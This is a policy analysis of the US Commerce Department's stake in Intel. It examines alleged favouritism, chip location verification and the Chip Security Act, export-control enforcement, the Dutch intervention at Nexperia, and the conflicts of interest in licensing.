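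Some of this has already happened. *Apple Is Giving Intel’s Turnaround Some Momentum*, a column excerpted on bubbles.town, argues that the government's investment has done well partly because the White House "has made sure of it". In August 2025, Commerce's lawyer told Intel to consider the value of the administration's support with customers. Trump's post about Apple sent Intel's shares up 9 percent, adding about $3 billion to the value of the shares Commerce then owned outright. In the same post, Trump praised the return on the government's stake, CBS News reports in *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*.

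Commerce's stake in Intel may matter more than its size suggests. Commerce owned about 5.5 percent after the August 2026 share sale, so if a new customer raised Intel's market value by $1 billion, the government would gain about $55 million, far less than a broad tariff on chips would raise. But officials do not keep the money either way. They seem to care more about credit for a successful investment, and Trump and Lutnick have staked their reputations on Intel.

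Defenders of the stake can also argue that the agreement gives Commerce no say over Intel's customers. This largely answers the fear that officials will allocate Intel's wafers, but it does little to answer the fear of favouritism, because officials can press buyers instead. Nothing in the agreement stops Lutnick from asking Cook to use Intel, and Intel's board has little reason to object, given its duty to shareholders.

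A more practical reply is that favouritism would drive buyers away. Intel warned in August 2025 that the stake might cause "adverse reactions" among international customers and others, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*. More than 70 percent of Intel's revenue came from outside the United States. A foreign chip designer might worry that Washington would put its orders last in a crisis. It would have the same worry about TSMC's Arizona fabs, where American priority orders also apply.

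So far there is little sign of buyers leaving. The Japanese company Socionext chose Intel a year after the government took its stake, and TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) lists eight large American companies that were reportedly evaluating 14A in September. But a shortage makes buyers less choosy, and some that resent the pressure may sign anyway and then order very little. Wafer purchases will be better evidence than announcements, especially once TSMC has spare capacity or another administration takes office.

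The evidence for favouritism is also incomplete. The administration has encouraged TSMC to build in the United States too, and officials who want more American chipmaking would have reason to promote Intel even if the government owned none of it, as Raimondo's efforts suggest. A tariff exemption that counted chips from Intel but not from TSMC's Arizona fabs would be much clearer evidence that the government was protecting its investment. Published accounts of Apple's talks describe officials recommending Intel by name but mention no such exemption.

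## Could ownership put security features into chips?

A government that owns shares in a foundry would find it hard to add location verification, or any other security feature, to the AI chips that smugglers want, because a foundry can choose its customers but doesn't decide what their chips do.

### From the design to the working feature

A designer such as Nvidia describes a chip's circuits in code and turns the code into a layout, the patterns for each layer of the chip. The foundry reproduces those patterns in silicon. Some security features need dedicated circuits, such as protected storage for a secret key unique to each chip. Others run in *firmware*, the low-level software that operates the chip. The designer writes the firmware and can update it after the chip is sold.

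Location verification may not need new circuits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration of the ping method on Nvidia's H100, a processor that went on sale in 2022. TSMC, which made the chips, did not have to change anything.

Transformer's example is a chip that should be in Malaysia. Each time a trusted server pings the chip, it replies with proof of its identity, created with its secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 150*t* kilometres from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest province of China, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or on the mainland. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds,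 the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, which is far enough to include Shenzhen, but the delay might just be due to a busy network.

The method depends heavily on the key staying secret. A smuggler who copied it from a chip could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the server while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Pings also don't show who is using a chip, so they would not catch a Chinese company that rented one in Malaysia over the internet. CSET ranks pings above video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips for checking, but recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

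A foundry could in theory add circuits to a customer's layout. It would need the customer's agreement to do so openly, and if it did so secretly it would probably lose most of its business once anyone found out.

Intel decides what goes into its own Xeon server processors and AI accelerators, though it has sold far fewer accelerators than Nvidia. Its foundry customers design the chips it makes for them. Rapidus is only a foundry, so the Japanese government cannot use it to put a feature into an AI chip unless the chip's designer agrees.

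### Asking as a shareholder

American securities rules let even small shareholders raise a subject with a company. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 14a-8, as it stood in 2025, an investor who had owned $25,000 of a company's stock for a year could put a short proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. The Commerce Department has owned far more Intel stock than that for over a year.

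But a company may leave out a shareholder proposal that deals with its "ordinary business operations", and the functions of its products are a standard example. There is an exception for major questions of public policy, which might cover the smuggling of AI chips. The company might still be able to exclude a proposal that prescribed a particular technical method, because it can also exclude attempts to micromanage it. Most proposals that reach a vote are only requests, which the directors can decline even if they pass, because Delaware law leaves management to the board.

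Commerce has promised, with narrow exceptions, to vote against any proposal that Intel's board does not recommend. It could apparently propose location verification and then have to vote against its own proposal if the board did not recommend it.

A shareholder proposal at Nvidia would make more sense, since Nvidia designs the chips that smugglers most want. Any pension fund with $25,000 of Nvidia stock could submit one. Commerce's billions of dollars in Intel shares would not give it that right.

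Pressure on managers is more realistic. Lip-Bu Tan sought Lutnick's approval before selling new stock, so he would probably listen if Lutnick asked for location verification in Intel's accelerators. Adding it would not cost Intel much, especially if it needed only firmware. But Tan could not make that decision for Intel's foundry customers, who could take their orders elsewhere if he insisted on the feature in their own chips.

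Nvidia has taken a small step in this direction without a government shareholder. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation. When Nvidia announced the tool, Congress had been considering a tracking requirement for seven months, which may have encouraged the company. But customers run the tool themselves, and smugglers have no reason to do so.

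### Asking as a customer

A government can specify any features it wants in the chips it buys. The US government does this for defence chips and may well do so under Secure Enclave, whose detailed requirements are not public. But a military buyer mainly wants to know that nobody has tampered with a chip or copied its design. It is very unlikely to want the chips in its own weapons to answer signals from a location server.

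Purchasing rules could affect commercial chips if the government refused to buy from any designer whose exports lacked location verification. A 2018 law set a precedent by barring federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. But that restriction required legislation, and Congress could instead legislate to regulate the exported chips directly.

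### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to doing so. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the effort on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

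The text of the defence bill came out on December 8. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that same week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The chip measures gained support after a scandal at Nvidia, a company in which the government has announced no shares. That scandal has therefore done more for location verification than anything known to have happened at Intel.

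*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered for the House defence bill in June, gives the clearest account of how the requirement would work, though negotiators may have changed details since. Commerce would have 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. After that, companies could export advanced data-centre chips only with a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination.

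The requirement has weakened with each version. The table draws on the original Senate text on the U.S. Congress website, Rehman's comparison of the 2025 and March 2026 versions, and Huizenga's amendment.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed before exports need a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Acceptable mechanisms | Location verification | Several, including on-site audits | Several, including audits and a company's own attestations |
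| How far Commerce must go | – | To the maximum extent practicable | As far as fits its own recommendations |
| Reporting chips that fail the check | Required | Required | Commerce may require it |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Making the reports optional could matter a lot. The simplest way for a smuggler to defeat a ping is to disconnect the chip from the internet, so a missing reply is one of the most useful clues the system can produce. If nobody has to tell Commerce about missing replies, the designer may be the only one who knows about them.

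The attestations are a concession to large American cloud companies, which could certify that they still control all their chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. This is reasonable if the company actually operates the building. Rehman's complaint about the audits is more serious. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so the owner of a data centre might have time to hide the evidence.

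CSET also recommends letting companies choose their own method only during a testing period, after which Commerce could mandate the methods that worked best. Under the June text, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so if the bill became law at the end of 2026, Commerce could take until the end of 2030.

### What shares would add to such a law

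The law would apply to a chip designer whoever owned it, and it would leave out most of what Intel does.

| Chip | Who decides its functions | Treatment under the June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI processor made by TSMC | Nvidia | Needs a mechanism when exported |
| Intel AI accelerator | Intel | Needs a mechanism if it is powerful enough for the export rules to cover it |
| Intel Xeon server processor | Intel | Exempt, because it is a central processing unit |
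| A customer's AI chip made in an Intel fab | The customer | Needs a mechanism, but Commerce need not place the duty on Intel |

Foundries would still have some obligations. Commerce could keep a record of where exported chips are and who is using them, and could require anyone involved in designing, making or selling the chips to supply information for it. This requirement would cover both Intel's foundry and TSMC, whereas Commerce's shares in Intel give it no right to the company's customer records.

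The government might still use its influence at Intel to try a feature early. Intel could add location verification to its accelerators before the deadline and share the results, which would help because industry groups call the technology untested. It could also develop a secure key store for foundry customers to use in their own designs. A research grant would pay for either project just as well, and would probably attract more designers if any foundry could use the results.

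State ownership could make the most difference to security features that the law does not require. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require *kill switches*, which would disable a chip remotely; *geofencing*, which would restrict what a chip can do outside a permitted area; or location checks that need hardware changes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the Act's wording does not forbid them. Nothing in it would stop a company from installing one at the request of a large shareholder.

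Such a request could also stay private. To require a feature by regulation, Commerce would have to consult the public and publish the rule, and security researchers could point out its faults. A conversation between an official and a chief executive has none of those safeguards. The features that the government might obtain through ownership, beyond those the law lets it require, are therefore mostly the ones that foreign buyers have most reason to fear.

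### Foreign buyers and the fear of backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden way to get into or control a device. Foreign customers may suspect that a company partly owned by the US government will build one if the government asks. That suspicion could cost Intel sales outside the United States, which brought in 76 percent of its 2024 revenue, or about $40 billion. When Intel warned investors that the stake might harm this business, it gave foreign subsidy laws as an example and did not mention backdoors.

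China has voiced that suspicion about Nvidia, which has no American state shareholder. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who supposedly said that Nvidia could already track its chips and turn them off remotely. It also cited the call in Congress for tracking (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

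At that point the Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction, so a proposal alone gave Chinese officials a reason, or a pretext, to question Nvidia. They had other motives too, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, added that such mechanisms had reportedly been found in American exports already. This probably referred to a Reuters report, published a few days earlier, that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers. Those trackers were not functions of the chips, but a buyer who has read about secret devices in the packaging may not care about the distinction. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that Beijing objected again in July 2026, when Congress moved to put the chip measures in the defence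 bill.

Intel faced similar accusations before the US government owned any of it. In October 2024 a Chinese cybersecurity association accused the company of building backdoors into its processors and called for an official review of its products. The government's shares may make such accusations easier to believe. A better test of their effect is whether a buyer in Germany or India who trusted Intel before the government owned shares still does, but there is little public evidence either way.

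Nvidia has made the fullest case against building remote controls into chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer published in August 2025, points out that the company's processors are used in medical scanners, air traffic systems and self-driving cars. A kill switch would put all of them at risk if criminals or a hostile government learned to use it. The post cites the Clipper Chip as a warning, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The US government proposed this encryption chip in 1993 and planned to keep copies of the keys so that police could listen to calls. A researcher found a flaw in the police access system the next year, and the government eventually abandoned the chip.

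The argument is persuasive about kill switches but weaker about location checks. A chip can answer a ping without accepting commands, so an attacker who broke the system would learn roughly where the chip was but could not stop it. That could still be harmful. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the same chips go into sensitive American government and military systems, so an attacker might find those too. The June amendment would not apply to chips inside the United States, which should help if the designer can turn the feature off there. It would also require Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks when it develops stronger mechanisms.

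Supporters reply that a feature everyone knows about and can inspect is different from a backdoor. Nvidia leaves some room for this argument, because it objects to controls that could disable its processors "without user knowledge and consent". A designer could publish the code for a location check and let buyers record every message the chip sends. CSET recommends that an independent company, certified by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That would be especially sensible for Intel's chips, since Commerce both regulates Intel and owns shares in it.

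This is a good answer to doubts about the disclosed feature, but it cannot show that the chip contains no undisclosed ones. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and no ordinary customer can check them all for a hidden circuit. Buyers have to trust the designer and the foundry, and that trust may depend partly on who owns those companies.

They have a historical reason to be wary. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. They had the machines rigged so they could read the customers' messages, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. Ownership worked there because the two agencies controlled a company that designed its own products, and because the customers did not know who owned it. Commerce agreed to take only about a tenth of Intel, and the stake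 is public, so a spy agency that wanted a backdoor in Intel's chips would be better off if the government had never bought the shares.

There is no well-documented case of a government using its shares in a chipmaker to ask for location verification, a kill switch or anything similar. A private request might never become public, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no government has made one. The nearest known case is Commerce's planned award to OBSIDIA Semiconductors, where the grant could pay for the same security research even if Commerce took no shares.

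## Could ownership help enforce compute controls?

A location check can suggest that a chip has left the country where its buyer said it would stay, but someone still has to act on that information. To enforce compute controls, a government needs knowledge of who receives and uses the chips, the power to stop a sale, and penalties large enough to make companies careful. The US Commerce Department has almost none of these as Intel's shareholder, but it has all three as the regulator of chip exports, though its knowledge is patchy.

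### Commerce as shareholder and as regulator

| What enforcement needs | Commerce as Intel's shareholder | Commerce as regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of who receives chips | Intel's public reports, and some records when Commerce sells shares | Licence applications, record-keeping rules, subpoenas and inspections |
| Power to stop a sale | None | Refusing a licence, or blacklisting the buyer |
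| A penalty | Selling its shares, which could lower their value | Fines, prosecution and loss of export privileges |

The civil fine for an export violation can reach $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to Compute Law Blog. A company that shipped $100 million of chips without a licence could therefore be fined up to $200 million. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, can also bar a company from exporting at all, which would probably worry Intel more than a fine.

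The main weakness of ownership as an enforcement tool is that the state may still not know where chips end up. Smugglers often get them from distributors, server makers or data centres, after the designer has made an apparently legal sale. Even full information rights at Intel might not reveal these resales, because Intel may not know about them.

A state shareholder may not learn what a foundry knows about its direct customers. Taiwan's government had a representative on TSMC's board while Huawei was allegedly using front companies to buy chips, but directors review budgets and factory plans and would rarely look into a single customer. The alleged scheme came to light in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. BIS responded with its due diligence rules for foundries.

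### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may be able to rent them from a data centre in another country. The BIS rule of November 19, 2026 requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips will give such companies "significant" computing power. In export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape the rule by refusing to ask.

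According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H200s.

Suppose a Norwegian data centre rents 500 H200s to a Chinese AI company. That comes to 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold. The operator then rents the same company another 300 at a second site. If the two sites work as a single system, BIS counts them together, for a total of 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips years ago for another purpose. Data centres that were already over the threshold when the rule came out have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

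To get the same coverage through ownership, the US government would need information rights and vetoes at Nvidia, AMD, server makers and every data centre operator that might rent to a Chinese customer. The rule covers all of them, including many foreign companies in which the government could not easily buy shares. BIS had already stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign offices of Chinese companies.

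Licences also give BIS information that shareholders rarely see. A January 2026 policy for selling certain chips to China requires exporters to name any intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Exporters must also check their customers and have an independent American laboratory test the chips.

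None of this guarantees that BIS will catch violations. The operator of a data centre usually knows best who is using its chips, but may lose a valuable customer by disclosing it. More inspectors and technical checks would help, but shares in Intel would not, because the operator is usually a separate company and the chips are mostly Nvidia's.

### What the surviving grant covenants can do

The covenants remaining in Intel's CHIPS Act contract are closer to a compliance tool than the government's shares are. Two of them limit Intel's dealings with foreign countries and companies, and the Commerce Department can monitor and punish breaches of both.

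The covenant on *foreign expansion* follows a section of the CHIPS Act that applies for ten years after an award. During that time, Intel may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for older types of chips. Under the Act, a company must tell Commerce if it plans a significant expansion there, and Commerce has 90 days to decide whether the plan would break the rules. If it would, the company must prove within 45 days that it has abandoned the plan or repay its award. The limit could matter for Intel because it packages and tests chips at a plant in Chengdu.

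The covenant on *joint research and licensing* bars Intel from knowingly sharing sensitive work with certain foreign entities, such as companies under Chinese jurisdiction. Under the Act, Commerce must first tell the company which technologies raise national security concerns. The covenant could cover a research partnership that export law does not, for instance because each item the partners exchanged was harmless on its own.

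If Intel breached either covenant, it might have to repay as much as $7.9 billion in grants, equal to the maximum fixed fines for about 21,000 export violations. Intel's summary of the contract includes no requirement that Commerce return its shares if it recovers the money. If Intel lost $7.9 billion in value, Commerce's 5.5 percent holding would lose about $430 million, far less than the repayment. Owning shares should therefore not discourage the department much from enforcing the covenants.

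Neither covenant covers chip sales. If Intel sold AI accelerators to a suspicious reseller in Singapore, export law would apply but the covenants would not. The covenants add the most where export law is weakest, such as when a company expands a Chinese factory using machines that need no licence. Similar conditions apply to other companies that receive CHIPS Act grants, whether or not the government owns shares in them.

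### The tools Intel tested

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Intel had tested two tools from ACM Research, a Californian company, for possible use in its 14A process. The tools remove material from silicon wafers. According to the Reuters story, carried by The Standard as *Intel has tested chipmaking tools from firm with sanctioned China unit*, the US government had barred ACM's units in Shanghai and South Korea from receiving American technology, accusing them of helping China use commercial technology for military purposes. ACM denies the accusation.

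Reuters had no evidence that Intel had broken the law, and could not establish whether Intel had decided to use the tools in production. The blacklist restricts what companies may send to ACM's foreign units, but it does not generally forbid an American chipmaker from buying machines from the Californian parent. The worry is that a toolmaker's engineers can learn a lot about a manufacturing process while adjusting their machines to it, and might pass that knowledge to Chinese factories.

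Republican lawmakers accused Intel that week of threatening national security (Alper, *Republican lawmakers decry Intel's testing of Chinese-linked tools after Reuters report*, 2025). In March 2026, six senators from both parties wrote to Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan (Bloomberg Law, *US Senators Press Intel Over Ties to Firm With Sanctioned Units*, 2026). They asked whether Intel had consulted BIS and how it protected its know-how. They also asked Intel to promise in writing not to test or use equipment from companies with blacklisted affiliates without BIS approval (Office of Senator Slotkin, *Slotkin, Warren, Cotton Press Intel on Its Reported Use of Chipmaking Tools*, 2026).

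No public evidence suggests that state ownership prevented the tests or brought them to light. Some of the testing may have happened before Commerce bought its shares in August 2025, and Intel may have told officials about it privately. But the agreement gave Commerce no right to information about Intel's suppliers, and the public learned about the tests from journalists. The senators then asked Intel to answer to BIS, the regulator, and apparently did not suggest that Commerce use its shareholder powers.

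The stake may have made the story more embarrassing, and embarrassment can change a company's behaviour. But even without the stake, lawmakers would have had much the same complaint, because Intel had also received billions in grants. A grant covenant on equipment suppliers would have addressed the problem directly. Instead, Commerce removed most of the restrictions in Intel's grant contract on the day it received its shares.

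### Nexperia: power over a company without shares

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took power over some decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in which it owned no shares. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company. It makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, so the case has little to do with AI computing power, but it is a good test of what a government can do by law alone.

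Vincent Karremans, the economy minister, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used before. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) describes it as legislation meant for national emergencies. The Act does not spell out the powers Karremans claimed or set criteria for using them (Taylor Wessing, 2025), so he seems to have had wide discretion.

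Karremans gave his reasons two weeks later in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that the executive owned. Another letter with the same title, dated November 19, 2025, names the executive as Zhang Xuezheng and says there were plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once the transfer had gone far enough.

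The order let the minister block or reverse decisions that could harm the company, its future as a European business or Europe's chip supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production could continue, and the order could last a year at most. It resembled a golden share's veto, except that the government needed no share and had not agreed with the owner which decisions the veto would cover. Karremans denied that the state had taken control and compared its role to a supervisor's.

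A court changed who ran Nexperia more than the minister's order did. The day after the order, some of the company's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the branch of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and moved all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The government took part in the case as an interested party but has always said that the court acted independently. When the court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it said the minister's order had played no role in its decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* shows that Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares but had temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

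The United States had also blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024 and was preparing to extend its export restrictions to subsidiaries like Nexperia. According to court papers published in October 2025, American officials told the Dutch that summer that Zhang would probably have to leave before Nexperia could get an exemption. Karremans says he acted without instructions from any country. But the prospect of American restrictions clearly concerned everyone involved, even though the US government, too, owned no shares in Nexperia.

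#### China's response

On October 4 China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sends many of them to China to be cut into chips, packaged and tested, so customers ran short of chips and some had to stop production.

The United States and China announced a deal on November 1 to restart exports. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, citing China's "show of goodwill" (Dutch government, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites. A member of parliament from the Volt party accepted that the government had needed to act but compared the minister to a driver at full throttle who had forgotten to update the navigation (record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house).

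By then the company had split. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia lost actual control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that a Dongguan court later froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's shares in several Chinese subsidiaries. Wingtech's executive chairman has threatened to claim up to $8 billion from the Dutch state, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

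#### The position in late 2026

On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. Fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. The court confirmed that the officials it had appointed may look for a long-term solution. They are now asking whether investors would want a majority or minority stake, but deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to sell a majority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), they argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia, partly because of export controls in several countries. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and that the company maintains the ruling has no effect in China.

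Wingtech owned Nexperia, which owned its main Chinese subsidiaries outright. Yet Wingtech lost control of the business in the Netherlands, and Nexperia lost control of the business in China. In both places, local courts, officials and managers mattered more than who owned the shares. A government can therefore take control of a chipmaker on its own territory without buying shares, but shares would not have given the Dutch government control of the plants in China.

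A golden share might still have been useful. If the Netherlands had obtained one before Wingtech bought Nexperia, with a veto over moving production, the minister could have blocked the transfers without an emergency law, and Wingtech would have known about the veto from the start. That might have made the dispute less heated. A legal condition on the purchase could have had the same effect.

### What a licensing decision could cost the shareholder

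Commerce now has a financial interest in Intel, whose exports it licenses. Intel warned its other shareholders about this combination, noting that the government has "substantial additional powers" over the laws that affect the company. The table shows what Commerce would lose on paper if a licensing decision cut Intel's share price by 10 percent.

| Share price | Shares counted | Value | Cost of a 10% fall |
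|---|---|---|---|
| $95.00 (August 2026 share sale) | All 433.3 million | $41.2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $95.00 | About 290 million owned outright | $27.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $57.40 (November 27, 2026) | All 433.3 million | $24.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $57.40 | About 290 million owned outright | $16.6 billion | $1.7 billion |

A 10 percent fall would be a severe reaction. In May 2024 the Biden administration revoked Intel's licences to sell certain chips to Huawei, and Intel's shares fell by about 2 percent that day. The same fall at the November 2026 price would cost Commerce about $330 million. China provided more than a quarter of Intel's revenue in 2024, so a ban on a large part of Intel's ordinary business there could easily cost more.

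The conflict extends to decisions about Intel's competitors. Even an honest official might be slightly more willing to support a doubtful restriction on AMD or TSMC because Intel would gain from it.

### The government's cut of chip sales to China

The administration's arrangements with Nvidia and AMD create a more direct conflict, though they involve no shareholding. In August 2025 the companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, so $10 billion of such sales by Nvidia would bring the government $1.5 billion in cash. It would receive nothing if BIS refused the export licences.

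The payment's legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not let BIS charge a fee for a licence application. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation to implement the payment. Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* still described both companies as giving up 15 percent in March 2026.

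For more powerful chips, the government uses a tariff instead. On January 15, 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China and began to consider applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The chips are subject to a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but they must be tested in an American laboratory before they go to China, so the government can charge the tariff when they enter the United States.

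A tariff on imports has a firmer legal basis than a charge for an export licence, though one could argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, because the chips enter the country only to leave again. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue while the payments give them access to a large market, and others might struggle to show that the payments harmed them. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule does not include ending the January policy.

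The tariff gives the government a stronger reason to approve sales than its Intel shares do. A licence for Nvidia brings in tariff revenue if Chinese customers buy the chips, but the government's shares gain value from an Intel licence only if investors care about the licence. The tariff could also bring in more money. At 25 percent, it could raise $2.5 billion a year on $10 billion of chips, more than Commerce would gain on paper if Intel's shares rose 10 percent from their November price.

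### Does the money influence the regulator?

Defenders can answer that these sums are small compared with what export controls are meant to protect. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so a loss of $1.7 billion on Intel's shares would equal about two hours of spending. A president who believed a sale would help China's military would surely not allow it to avoid such a loss. But most licensing decisions are less clear, and Trump and Lutnick, who have claimed credit for the gains on Intel, would not want to explain a loss the administration had caused.

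Another reply is that the people who decide on licences do not manage the shares. BIS has its own staff, and the Defense, State and Energy departments also review licence applications and can appeal decisions they oppose. BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If Commerce's interest in Intel had made it reluctant to regulate, other parts of the government could evidently go ahead.

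This helps less than it might, because BIS and the officials who arranged the Intel deal answer to the same commerce secretary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also in the Oval Office when Trump proposed taking shares in Intel. The whole administration has an interest in the investment, so moving a decision to another department does not entirely remove the conflict.

The best public evidence against favouritism comes from another part of Commerce, the Patent and Trademark Office. In March 2026 its director, John Squires, ruled that partial government ownership can disqualify a company from challenging patents before the office's appeal board. The case concerned a Chinese display maker, but Squires wrote that the principle applied equally to the US government. Intel has filed around 275 such challenges since 2011, so losing access could be expensive. Squires left room to treat Intel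 differently by adding that the percentage a government owns may not settle the matter. But the office probably would not have raised the issue if it were set on protecting the Intel investment.

Lutnick has promoted Intel to customers who depend on his department, and BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales in the same month the government began to collect money from those sales. Neither fact proves that money influenced a licence. The administration also argued that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American chips, a view many in the industry held before anyone proposed a payment.

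The November rule is weak evidence as well. It tightened controls while the government owned part of Intel, but it mostly affected AI processors and the data centres that rent them out, where Intel has relatively little business. A better test would be a decision that cost Intel heavily, such as refusing it a large licence that AMD had received. BIS keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot look for such cases. Congress can request the records and could compare BIS's approval rates and processing times for Intel and its competitors before and after August 2025.
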